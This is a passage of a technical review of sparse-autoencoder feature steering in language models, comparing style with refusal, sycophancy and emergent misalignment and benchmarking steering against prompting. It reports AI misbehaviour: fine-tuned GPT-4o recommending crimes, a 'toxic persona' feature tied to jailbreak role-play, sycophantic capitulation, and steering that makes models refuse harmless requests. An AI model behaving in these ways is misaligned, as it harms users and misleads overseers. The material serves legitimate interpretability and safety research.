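On average, switching off a style feature raised the loss about 37 times as much as switching off an alignment feature in the 2B model, and about 6 times as much in the 9B model. Switching off all the alignment features in the 2B model raised the loss by only 0.05, so rounding alone could put the 2B ratio anywhere from about 31 to 46.

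These ratios show what the training rewards. If the preferred answers tend to have tidier formatting, an adapter can lower the loss by favouring tidy formatting, whether or not those answers are more honest. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". The researchers didn't train the adapter to change only the style of an answer, so its reliance on style features doesn't mean that those features isolate style.

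Other results suggest that they don't. In the 9B model, switching off both categories together raised the loss by 1.64, well above the sum of the separate increases, 0.96, so the two categories interact. The researchers also trained a new 9B adapter that could not use style features. Its loss was 2.62, nearly as low as the original adapter's 2.46, which means other features could largely replace the style features.

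The original adapters also badly damaged the models. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.45% | 75.73% |
| Adapter | 7.05% | 0.00% |
| Adapter without style features | 1.97% | 18.57% |
| Whole model trained with SimPO | 4.40% | 77.78% |

Training the whole 2B model with SimPO did similar damage, so the objective itself may be the cause in that model. The 9B model kept its mathematical ability when SimPO changed all its weights, which suggests the adapter caused the collapse. General answers also got worse. The 9B model's win rate against a reference model's answers fell from 34.71% to 0.20%, and it recovered only to 5.57% when the adapter could not use style features.

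The categories are also approximate. The classifier's agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier relied on feature labels, which are a poor guide to steering.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early systematic test of steering complex behaviours with individual SAE features. They chose 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, then steered with each one while the model answered multiple-choice questions.

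All 29 features had a similar safe range. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Within the range, many features had the expected effect. Raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%.

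Selectivity was worse. A feature that fired on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but its age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while an immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded from such cases that the texts on which a feature fires do not reliably predict how it will affect the model's answers.

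Two features worked better, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Turning up either one tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. This is a useful degree of control over a complex behaviour, although multiple-choice questions can't show how the steered model would handle a sensitive subject in conversation.

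### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

Refusal is a better test of whether steering can change a model's judgement, because a good refusal depends on recognising that a request is harmful. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. To find candidate features for steering, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded the fewer than 100 features that were active during its refusal.

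They then clamped candidate features to 12 and counted refusals on 250 other prompts. Several features increased refusal, feature 22373 most strongly and consistently. The table shows its effect at two clamped values. The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised requests.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
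| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Gap between the two, in percentage points | 52.3 | 50.0 | 27.7 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

A single feature therefore gives strong control over how often the model refuses. Setting it to the higher value also lowered the average success rate of attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns, from 55.9% to 32.6%.

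The gap in the third row measures how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It barely changed at a clamped value of 10 and nearly halved at 12. Clamping the feature made Phi-3 Mini refuse more often but did not make it better at identifying which requests to refuse. Refusals have a recognisable form, usually an apology and a short explanation, so the tendency to produce them may be as easy to steer as a style.

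Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B gave a better result. The model refused 80.0% of unsafe prompts, up from 59.8%, and 11.9% of safe ones, up from 3.1%, so the gap between the two rates grew from about 57 to 68 points. MMLU accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered Phi-3 Mini lost accuracy without refusing to answer any test questions. On MMLU, it often just chose option C. Turning up a feature unrelated to safety, for Western philosophy, could lower accuracy even further, and the model then claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss therefore seems to come from steering this model strongly with this SAE, whatever the feature represents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE might have more precise features. The SAE in Anthropic's bias study had 34 million features, and these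 had useful effects at strengths that did little harm.

### Sycophancy and the sense of being in a conversation

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, provide much more systematic evidence on sycophancy than Templeton and colleagues' example of sycophantic praise. However, they steered with features for "addressivity", the quality of being directed at a particular listener or reader, rather than with a feature for sycophancy.

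Their hypothesis was that chat training teaches a model both to address someone and to please that person, and so links the two. They looked for features that respond to each of three cues:

- the chat template, meaning the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation
- the context, such as an instruction to respond to what the user says instead of continuing a text
- pronouns, such as "I think the answer is B" instead of "My friend thinks the answer is B"

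For each cue, they compared responses to inputs with the same content, with and without the cue. They selected two features: the one whose average activation rose most with the cue and the one whose average activation rose most without it. They then turned up one or the other, at strengths that kept MMLU accuracy within 5% of normal. The table shows the results for the context features in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

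| Measure of sycophancy | Unsteered | "Addressed" feature | "Not addressed" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it | 75.5% | 85.1% | 73.5% |
| Validates a user who was in the wrong, compared with human replies | +50 points | +81 points | +41 points |
| Accepts that user's framing, compared with human replies | +24 points | +37 points | +14 points |
| Debate turns before it changes its position | 3.18 | 2.39 | 3.76 |

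All four measures moved in the expected direction. Across features and measures, 58 of 60 comparisons in Gemma-2-9B-IT and 54 of 60 in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B were statistically significant in the intended direction. Random features at the same layer and strength had no such effect. In the base versions of both models, only 4 of 64 comparisons were significant in the intended direction, which fits the idea that chat training creates the link.

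Increasing sycophancy was easier than reducing it, at least on factual questions. The "not addressed" feature made the model abandon correct answers only 2 percentage points less often. It was better at reducing social sycophancy, such as accepting the user's account of a quarrel.

These features pass this report's test for control, one of four, but they do not isolate sycophancy. They respond to whether the model is writing a reply or a continuation, which is closer to genre than to flattery. Sun and colleagues also identified a separate sycophancy feature, which they used for measurement but not for steering. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, removing the context feature lowered the sycophancy feature's activation by 74% on questions about personal conflicts but raised it by 11% on factual questions. Taking the user's side in a personal conflict and giving in on a matter of fact may therefore depend on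 partly different processes.

### The toxic persona feature

The strongest counterexample to the claim that complex behaviour is harder to steer comes from OpenAI. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In one case, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice and then suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

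Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for features behind this change. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared interpretability with steering.) They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, then searched in three steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most.
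2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and scored how malicious its answers became.
3. They adjusted the strength for each promising feature so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

The most effective feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety rules by giving it a character to play. Turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models less so. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the usual tests found any misaligned answers.

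This is broad control over a complex behaviour, across many subjects and several fine-tuned models, and the answers mostly remained coherent. The researchers point out that their task was fairly easy in some respects, because they already knew which behaviour to look for, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief.

The result also blurs the distinction between style and complex behaviour. Most of the ten features are about a tone or a kind of writing:

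| Subject | Features among the ten strongest |
|---|---|
| Toxic speech | toxic persona |
| Sarcasm | sarcastic advice; sarcasm and satire; sarcasm in fiction; "what not to do" |
| Other tones | understatement; scathing reviews |
| Fiction and narration | conflict in fiction; miscellaneous narration; first-person narrative |

Many of these features respond to properties shared across long stretches of text, and fire on individual words that have no obvious connection to the concept. This is encouraging for anyone looking for features of tone, since it shows that an SAE can learn them.

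But the features changed more than tone. Turning up the sarcasm and satire feature made GPT-4o give more factually incorrect answers. This makes sense, because sarcastic advice, taken literally, is often the opposite of what the writer believes. The toxic persona feature, by contrast, made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors. Its answers read like those of a comically evil character, so even this feature strongly affects style.

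### Do persona features work in other models?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. From the features whose activation changed most, they chose about 30 candidates per model whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar traits. They then asked each steered model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each.

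In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Fine-tuning on bad advice had made at most 35% misaligned. Like OpenAI's toxic persona feature, the Gemma feature activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil character. The features that worked in the other models had weaker effects, and Llama and Qwen had the fewest working features.

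Only 20% of the hand-picked features caused misalignment. They still caused much more of it than features chosen at random from the same pool. In the three models with this control, the average best misalignment rate was between 2.2% and 4.6% for the hand-picked features and between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random ones. How much a feature's activation changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well it would steer.

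A feature that caused misalignment could not always remove it. One Gemma 2 feature reduced the misalignment rate of fine-tuned models to about 1%, but the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to reverse it across all the kinds of bad advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the original study, examined features whose activation had fallen during fine-tuning. Turning some of them back up made the models behave well again, but many of the most effective ones did little to cause misalignment when turned down. Causing a behaviour and removing it may therefore require different features.

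The persona features succeeded partly because researchers searched hard for them. OpenAI's team steered with 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that changed the behaviour most. Kialy and colleagues chose their features for informal register by where they activated, before steering with them. Equally strong style features could exist undiscovered. Repeating OpenAI's search with a score for formality instead of misalignment would make the comparison fairer.

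## What would make style easier to isolate?

Style might be easier to isolate than complex behaviour for four plausible reasons, but no study seems to have tested any of them by comparing the two. The best supported is that some styles show in single words, which a steering direction can make more likely whatever the text is about. This reason applies much more to British spelling and slang than to warmth or conciseness.

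| Possible reason | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Style markers are common in training text | Small SAEs have features for common styles, and only very large ones have features for rare dialects | Tested on subject matter, not on style |
| Style shows in single tokens | Spelling and slang are easier to steer than warmth or conciseness | Partly tested, mostly without SAEs |
| Style stays constant through a text | A constant push suits style, while complex behaviour needs a push that depends on the situation | Indirect tests only |
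| Style is easier to label and score | The gap shrinks when researchers measure both equally well | Plausible; methods clearly affect results, but nobody has measured their effect on the gap |

### Common in the training text

An SAE has a limited number of features, so training tends to use them for patterns that occur often. Templeton and colleagues found this for cities, foods and similar topics. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found evidence in two text-embedding models that SAEs recover the most common features first. Every text has a register, but few web pages contain a refusal. If frequency determines which features an SAE learns, smaller SAEs should be able to capture slang than refusal. Researchers could test this by training SAEs of several sizes on the same text, but nobody seems to have done so.

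Frequency may help to explain why an SAE has a feature, but it doesn't explain whether the feature can steer the model. Adjectives are extremely common, yet the adjective feature that Menon and colleagues found had almost no control over how many adjectives their model wrote.

A style can also be too common to get its own feature. The decoder adds a fixed offset, b_dec, to every reconstructed activation. If nearly all the training text used American spelling, this offset could account for that style, and a separate feature would only add to the sparsity penalty.

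How common a behavior is also depends on the training text. Refusals are rare on the web but frequent in chatbot conversations, so training an SAE on those conversations should narrow any gap between refusal and style that comes from frequency.

### Visible in single tokens

A model chooses between "colour" and "color" by giving each a logit. Ignoring a rescaling step, the logit is u · x, where x is the activation after the last layer and u is a vector that belongs to the token. Adding αd to x therefore changes the gap between the two logits by

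α(u_colour − u_color) · d

Nothing in this expression depends on the sentence, so the push is the same in a recipe as in a job application. The gap between the logits equals the log-odds of "colour" against "color", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If these are the only two options, the logistic function converts the log-odds z into the probability of "colour":

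p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Refusing or complying is also a choice between two options, so we can give it log-odds. The table uses invented starting values to show what happens when steering adds 4 to the log-odds of each choice.

| Choice | Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Colour" rather than "color" | −2 | 12% | 2 | 88% |
| Refusing a harmful request | 1 | 73% | 5 | 99% |
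| Refusing a harmless request | −5 | 0.7% | −1 | 27% |

Steering succeeds for spelling. When used for refusal, it makes the model turn down almost all harmful requests but also more than a quarter of harmless ones. Steering raises the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for both kinds of request, so the gap between them stays at 6. The model becomes more likely to refuse but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

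The refusal rates that O'Brien and colleagues measured in Phi-3 Mini roughly follow this pattern. When their averages are converted to log-odds, clamping the refusal feature to 10 added about 1.9 on unsafe prompts and 2.4 on safe ones, and clamping it to 12 added about 2.8 and 3.5. Refusal may have risen more on safe prompts because clamping adds more of a feature where it starts out less active.

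*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. An analysis with SAEs suggested that this happens because the kinds share a core of refusal features, and that further features specific to each kind shape the style of the refusal.

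Spelling depends on the situation too, although less often. Constant steering towards British spelling could turn "World Trade Center" into "World Trade Centre", or change the spelling in a quotation from an American author.

The formula also describes only a push after the last layer. When researchers steer earlier, the remaining layers can transform the push in complicated ways. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of those tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third one. These results show that doubling the steering strength won't necessarily produce twice as much of the same effect. However, the vectors were trained to produce such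 effects and didn't come from an SAE, so the results don't show how often SAE features behave this way.

### Building a direction from a few tokens

If style is easy to isolate because it shows in single tokens, it should be possible to build a steering direction for a style from the tokens alone. Makwana tried this in a small experiment from September 2026, *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, using the Jacobian lens. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the lens as a way to see which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one approximate conversion from a layer's activations to words.

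Makwana ran the conversion in reverse, starting with a couple of tokens related to a concept and deriving a direction that could steer Qwen3-1.7B. Makwana judged that this worked really well for simple behaviours, such as answering in capitals or speaking in an odd manner. The directions for complex behaviours that a few words can't clearly represent were brittle and tended to make the model hallucinate.

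The single-token explanation predicts this, but the evidence is weak because Makwana tested only one small model and did not use SAE features. The brittleness could also come partly from the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average, and that filtering them out makes the lens's readings more reliable.

The explanation also covers only part of style. A warm tone depends on many choices, such as what to mention first and how to phrase a criticism, and a concise answer differs from a wordy one mainly in what it leaves out. Consistently changing the probability of the same few words would not produce warmth or concision.

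### Constant through a text

Steering usually adds the same direction at every token, so it should suit properties that apply to every sentence of an answer, such as British spelling. It should suit refusal less well, because a good model refuses only some requests.

This could also explain why some dispositions steer well. Extraversion and the malice of OpenAI's toxic persona can affect every sentence, as tone does. Public figures are an exception, because steering did worst on them even though sounding like Marie Curie also affects every sentence.

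Standard SAEs aren't designed to find properties that last. They encode each token's activation separately, and nothing in their loss rewards a feature for staying on. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, changed this by dividing the features into two groups. The first 20% are meant to capture slowly changing information, such as the subject, and the rest to capture details of individual tokens, such as part of speech. Only the slow group has an extra term in the loss. Let z be the list of slow feature values for a token in one text, z′ the list for the token before it, and z′ⱼ the corresponding list from text j in the same training batch. The term is the average of

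−log [ exp(s(z, z′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, z′ⱼ)) ]

and the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. Here s is the cosine similarity, and the sum includes the text itself. The term is small when the slow features barely change from one token to the next but differ between texts. Without the comparison between texts, the SAE could make the term small by keeping the slow features the same everywhere.

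Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and Gemma 2 2B. They joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article and a mathematics question into one text. One of the eight most active features had the automatic label "Formal language". This is encouraging for finding a register feature, but the label alone doesn't show that the feature controls formality.

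Bhalla and colleagues also steered with 30 features and had a language model grade whether the concept appeared and whether the text stayed coherent. Slow features gave a better combination of the two than features from standard SAEs, including the best SAE available for the same model on Neuronpedia. Slow features also worked over a wider range of strengths, while strong steering with standard features often made the model repeat a token. They argue that steering usually keeps a feature on for a whole text, which is normal for a slow feature but unusual for one that responds to single tokens.

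This supports the idea that steering by a constant amount suits properties that persist through a text. But the slow group contains subjects as well as styles, and the main tests of what it captures covered subject, context and part of speech. So a slow feature for formal language might also respond to law or academic writing.

### Letting each feature set its own pace

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, question the division into two groups. When they measured how long features in a Temporal SAE lasted, the supposedly slow and fast groups were not clearly different. Their own design learns a separate rate for each feature:

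hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's activation on token t, hₜ is the running value the decoder uses, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 learned for each feature. If the feature doesn't fire again, its running value halves at every token when λ is 0.5, but takes about 69 tokens to halve when λ is 0.99.

Most features were fast, and a few were very slow. The fast features fired more often on nouns and the slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions, where a model may be gathering information about the context. Luo and colleagues did not test style, but they found that a simple classifier using only the slowest features could predict the subject of a passage nearly as well as one using features chosen for that purpose.

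They also found that after a standard feature fires, later activations stay more closely aligned with its direction, and that this lasts longer in real documents than in sentences shuffled together from different documents. After a model processes "colour", it might therefore retain some information about British spelling even while the feature for it is off, although this is conjecture.

In another test, Luo and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether a passage earlier in its context contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. Steering with slow features changed the answer more than steering with fast or standard features, even hundreds of tokens after the passage. Slow features can represent both a text's subject and a judgement about a situation, so separating slow from fast information won't separate style from complex behaviour.

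### Telling tokens from constancy

Spelling is visible in single tokens and also constant, so its success can't tell us which of the two matters more. Other properties have only one of these advantages:

| | Constant through the text | Depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in single tokens | British spelling | Writing "Dr" only for users who hold that title |
| Spread over many choices | Warm tone | Correcting users only when they are wrong |

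A model should be easier to steer towards using titles correctly than towards a warm tone if visible tokens matter more than constancy, and harder if constancy matters more. Refusal is close to the top right cell, since it often begins with recognisable words such as "I'm sorry" but is appropriate only in some situations. This would explain why refusals are easy to produce but hard to limit to the situations that call for them.

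Varying the steering strength with the situation should help with complex behaviour more than with style. In the worked example, adding 4 only on harmful requests would raise refusals of those requests to 99% and leave refusals of harmless ones at 0.7%. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Zhi Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an edit that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made to a small Qwen model that tended to repeat itself when doing mathematics. The edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that varied with the current activation. Training a "sensing vector" to set that strength improved the result further. The experiment tested mathematics, so it shows only that conditional steering can work, not that refusal needs it more than style does.

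### Behaviours with several dimensions

Complex behaviours might also be harder to isolate because they take up several dimensions, while an SAE feature has only one direction. The evidence on refusal is mixed. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for sets of directions b₁ to b_N such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

makes a model refuse more. Such a set of combinations is called a cone. Cones with up to five dimensions existed in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

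*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports instead that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. The first direction separated harmful from harmless requests much better than the others, and with three directions in the cone, the weakest separation was close to zero. Both findings can be true if several directions can produce refusal but only one works well across languages. In the languages where refusal failed most badly, even the first direction barely separated the requests because the model had not recognised the harm, a problem that steering refusal more strongly would not fix.

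A behaviour that spans several dimensions is harder to remove than to produce. If every direction in a five-dimensional cone increases refusal, one feature is enough to increase it, but removing that feature leaves the other directions in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that deleting refusal directions left other components of refusal behind.

However, simple behaviours can have many directions too. The post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, from a 2024 research programme, describes hundreds of directions at right angles to each other that each made a model write code. Formality probably has several too, since the ten shared slang features that Kialy and colleagues found pointed in mostly different directions. No study seems to have measured how many dimensions a style and a complex behaviour have in the same way, so it isn't clear that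 complex behaviours have more.

The SAE itself may cause tone to be spread over several features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes a problem called absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for legal terms might already include the formality of "hereby", so a general feature for formal register would stay off on that word. Someone checking the formality feature's coverage would then find gaps where the text is most formal.

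Another reason is that feature values can't be negative. A single direction in the model could run from slang to formal prose, but an SAE would need one feature for each end. This might be why the features for informal register had most of their effect at the informal end of the scale.

### Easier to label and score

A short program can check whether an answer is in capitals or count its British spellings. Judging sycophancy usually takes a person or a language model, and the result depends on how researchers define the term. Bas and Novak likewise describe their style cues as having clear criteria for success, and misalignment behaviours as hard to measure.

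A noisy measurement usually makes a property look harder to steer than it is. If a judge's errors are unrelated to steering, the correlation between steering strength and the judge's scores equals the true correlation multiplied by the judge's correlation with the truth. In the study of informal register, the English results showed a correlation of −0.51 between steering strength and the judge's scores, and 0.77 between the judge's scores and human ratings. If human ratings are accurate, the correlation between steering strength and actual formality would be −0.51 / 0.77, or about −0.66. Errors can also make a property look easier to steer, for instance if a judge counts damaged text as hallucination.

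Writing in capital letters is the easiest style to score, but Bas and Novak's vectors often did worse at it than prompting. Makwana's direction and Xie's feature both produced capital letters, so Bas and Novak's poor result is probably due to their method rather than the style.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report the same problem more generally. Concepts that seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how researchers extract the direction, including which tokens they take activations from. The number of examples also matters. Bas and Novak found that, for a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors made from more examples kept improving as the strength rose.

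Some methods may work less well for complex behaviours. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that varied datasets add noise to steering vectors, and they use an SAE to keep only the features that best distinguish the concept. Two texts can be identical except for their spelling, but examples of sycophancy differ in subject, wording and what the user got wrong, so vectors for sycophancy are likely to contain more noise than vectors for spelling.

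Even studies of the same behaviour can be hard to compare. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, notes that experiments on refusal use different data and formats to derive their directions, and different criteria for success. Comparing a study of refusal with one of formality is harder still, because the behaviours also differ.

Automatic labelling works better for some styles than others, however. Labels tend to describe single tokens, and Luo and colleagues found that descriptions of slow features were less accurate than those of fast ones (0.79 versus 0.89 on Gemma 2 2B). Researchers who search by label are therefore more likely to find a feature for "-our" spellings than one for a warm tone, even if the SAE contains both.

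## Does feature steering work as well as prompting and other methods?

A prompt is much better than an SAE feature at bringing a given topic into a model's answers. Better ways of choosing features have narrowed the gap since the first large comparison, but prompting still works better. SAE features may compare more favorably on style. In the few direct comparisons, they did about as well as a prompt at imitating a translator, and better at making a model write entirely in capitals or lower case.

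### The AxBench comparison

Wu and colleagues published the first large comparison, AxBench, in January 2025. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. They tried to make the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B include each concept in answers to unrelated instructions.

For the prompting condition, another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. Several of the other methods required training on example texts, including LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones.

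AxBench combines the LLM judge's 0-to-2 ratings for concept, instruction and fluency as a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

As any one of the three approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so the score also approaches zero, however good the other two are. The table shows three answers that Jørgensen and Hansen produced with SAE features and scored the same way.

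| Feature | What the user asked for | What the model wrote | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | "Good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Posters | A review of a symphony concert | A review full of posters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

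The answers about posters and China have the same arithmetic mean, but the one about China, a guide to Beijing, scores zero because it ignores the question. Golden Gate Claude would often have scored zero for the same reason.

The next table gives the average scores of five methods in AxBench. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 with the benchmark. Like steering with an SAE feature, ReFT-r1 steers along a single direction, but it learns that direction from examples of the concept.

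| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one in six answers steered with SAE features avoided a zero. Prompting worked better on the larger model than on the smaller one, probably because the larger model follows instructions better. SAE steering performed about the same on both.

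ReFT-r1, which also steers a model along one direction, scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. Steering along one direction can therefore work fairly well, and much of the SAEs' poor performance must come from the directions they supply. Filtering those directions by output score, as Arad and colleagues did, raised the SAE features' score to about half of prompting's at one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

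AxBench provides little direct evidence about style, because its concepts are mostly topics or particular words. A topic is often hard to fit with the instruction. For example, mentioning dinosaurs is hard when suggesting names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, whereas British spelling fits into almost any answer. Steering with a style feature might therefore lose fewer points for ignoring the instruction. But a prompt asking for British spelling would have the same advantage, so we can't infer which method would work better for style.

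### Features chosen with tagged data

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal. They suspected that SAEs had done badly in AxBench because their features were poorly labelled, so they made new labels from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

For every post, they measured the share of tokens on which each feature fired. They treated a feature as predicting a tag if this share passed a threshold, and compared the predictions with the real tags using a modified F1 score:

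F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP is the number where it wrongly predicts it, and FN is the number where it misses it. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With the settings used, w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so one false prediction counts as much as ten misses.

A heavy penalty for false predictions favours features with high precision over features with high recall. For a style such as British spelling, it could select a feature that fires reliably on "colour" but not on any other British spelling.

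After dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, the researchers kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They tested each feature at 20 strengths on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. On several forums, the features scored about 0.6, similar to LoRA's score on this model in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher. Tuning alone doesn't explain the result, because they had set up the method without using layer 17 or four of the forums.

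The two studies differ in ways that make a direct comparison risky:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | labels of SAE features | Stack Exchange tags |
| Features tested | one for each concept | the 50 best matches for each forum |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Steering method | adding the direction | clamping the feature |

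Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the scores largely matched those in AxBench, which rules out several of these differences as the main cause. The features from their own method also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of features accounts for part of the improvement.

They also suggest that choosing a strength for each feature helped. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The difference is that Wu and colleagues based each choice on only five answers at each strength, which gives a noisier estimate.

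The comparison with LoRA is the weakest part, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts and nobody retrained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting improved when the concepts were tags, perhaps because the tags are simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too. The method also finds concepts that the SAE represents well, which doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept that isn't among the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

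Some of the zero scores were judging errors. Turning up a feature for "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", meaning muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Turning up a feature for Spain made the model write a code example with a comment in Spanish, which also scored 0. The second error matters for style because the judge was checking for Spain as a subject and missed a change in the language of the text.

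Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model, and they point out that prompting has an advantage because chat models learn to follow prompts. They think steering is more useful for checking a feature's label, since a feature that makes a model write about dinosaurs probably represents dinosaurs.

### An Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude

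A public attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude shows how hard it can be to set the steering strength. The experimenters steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 and used scores like those in AxBench. The highest recorded activation for this feature was 4.77.

A steering strength that works for one prompt can be too strong or too weak for another. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it repeated nonsense. When a user asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

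The best steering strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer. Golden Gate Claude's setting of 10 times the feature's maximum activation would have been about 48 here, and nearly any strength above 20 produced nonsense. It isn't clear why Claude stayed coherent at such a high setting. It was a larger model with a different SAE, and Anthropic may have picked an unusually good feature.

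On 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, which means at least 56% of its answers scored zero on at least one of these measures. The unsteered model scored 1.67 overall when told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer.

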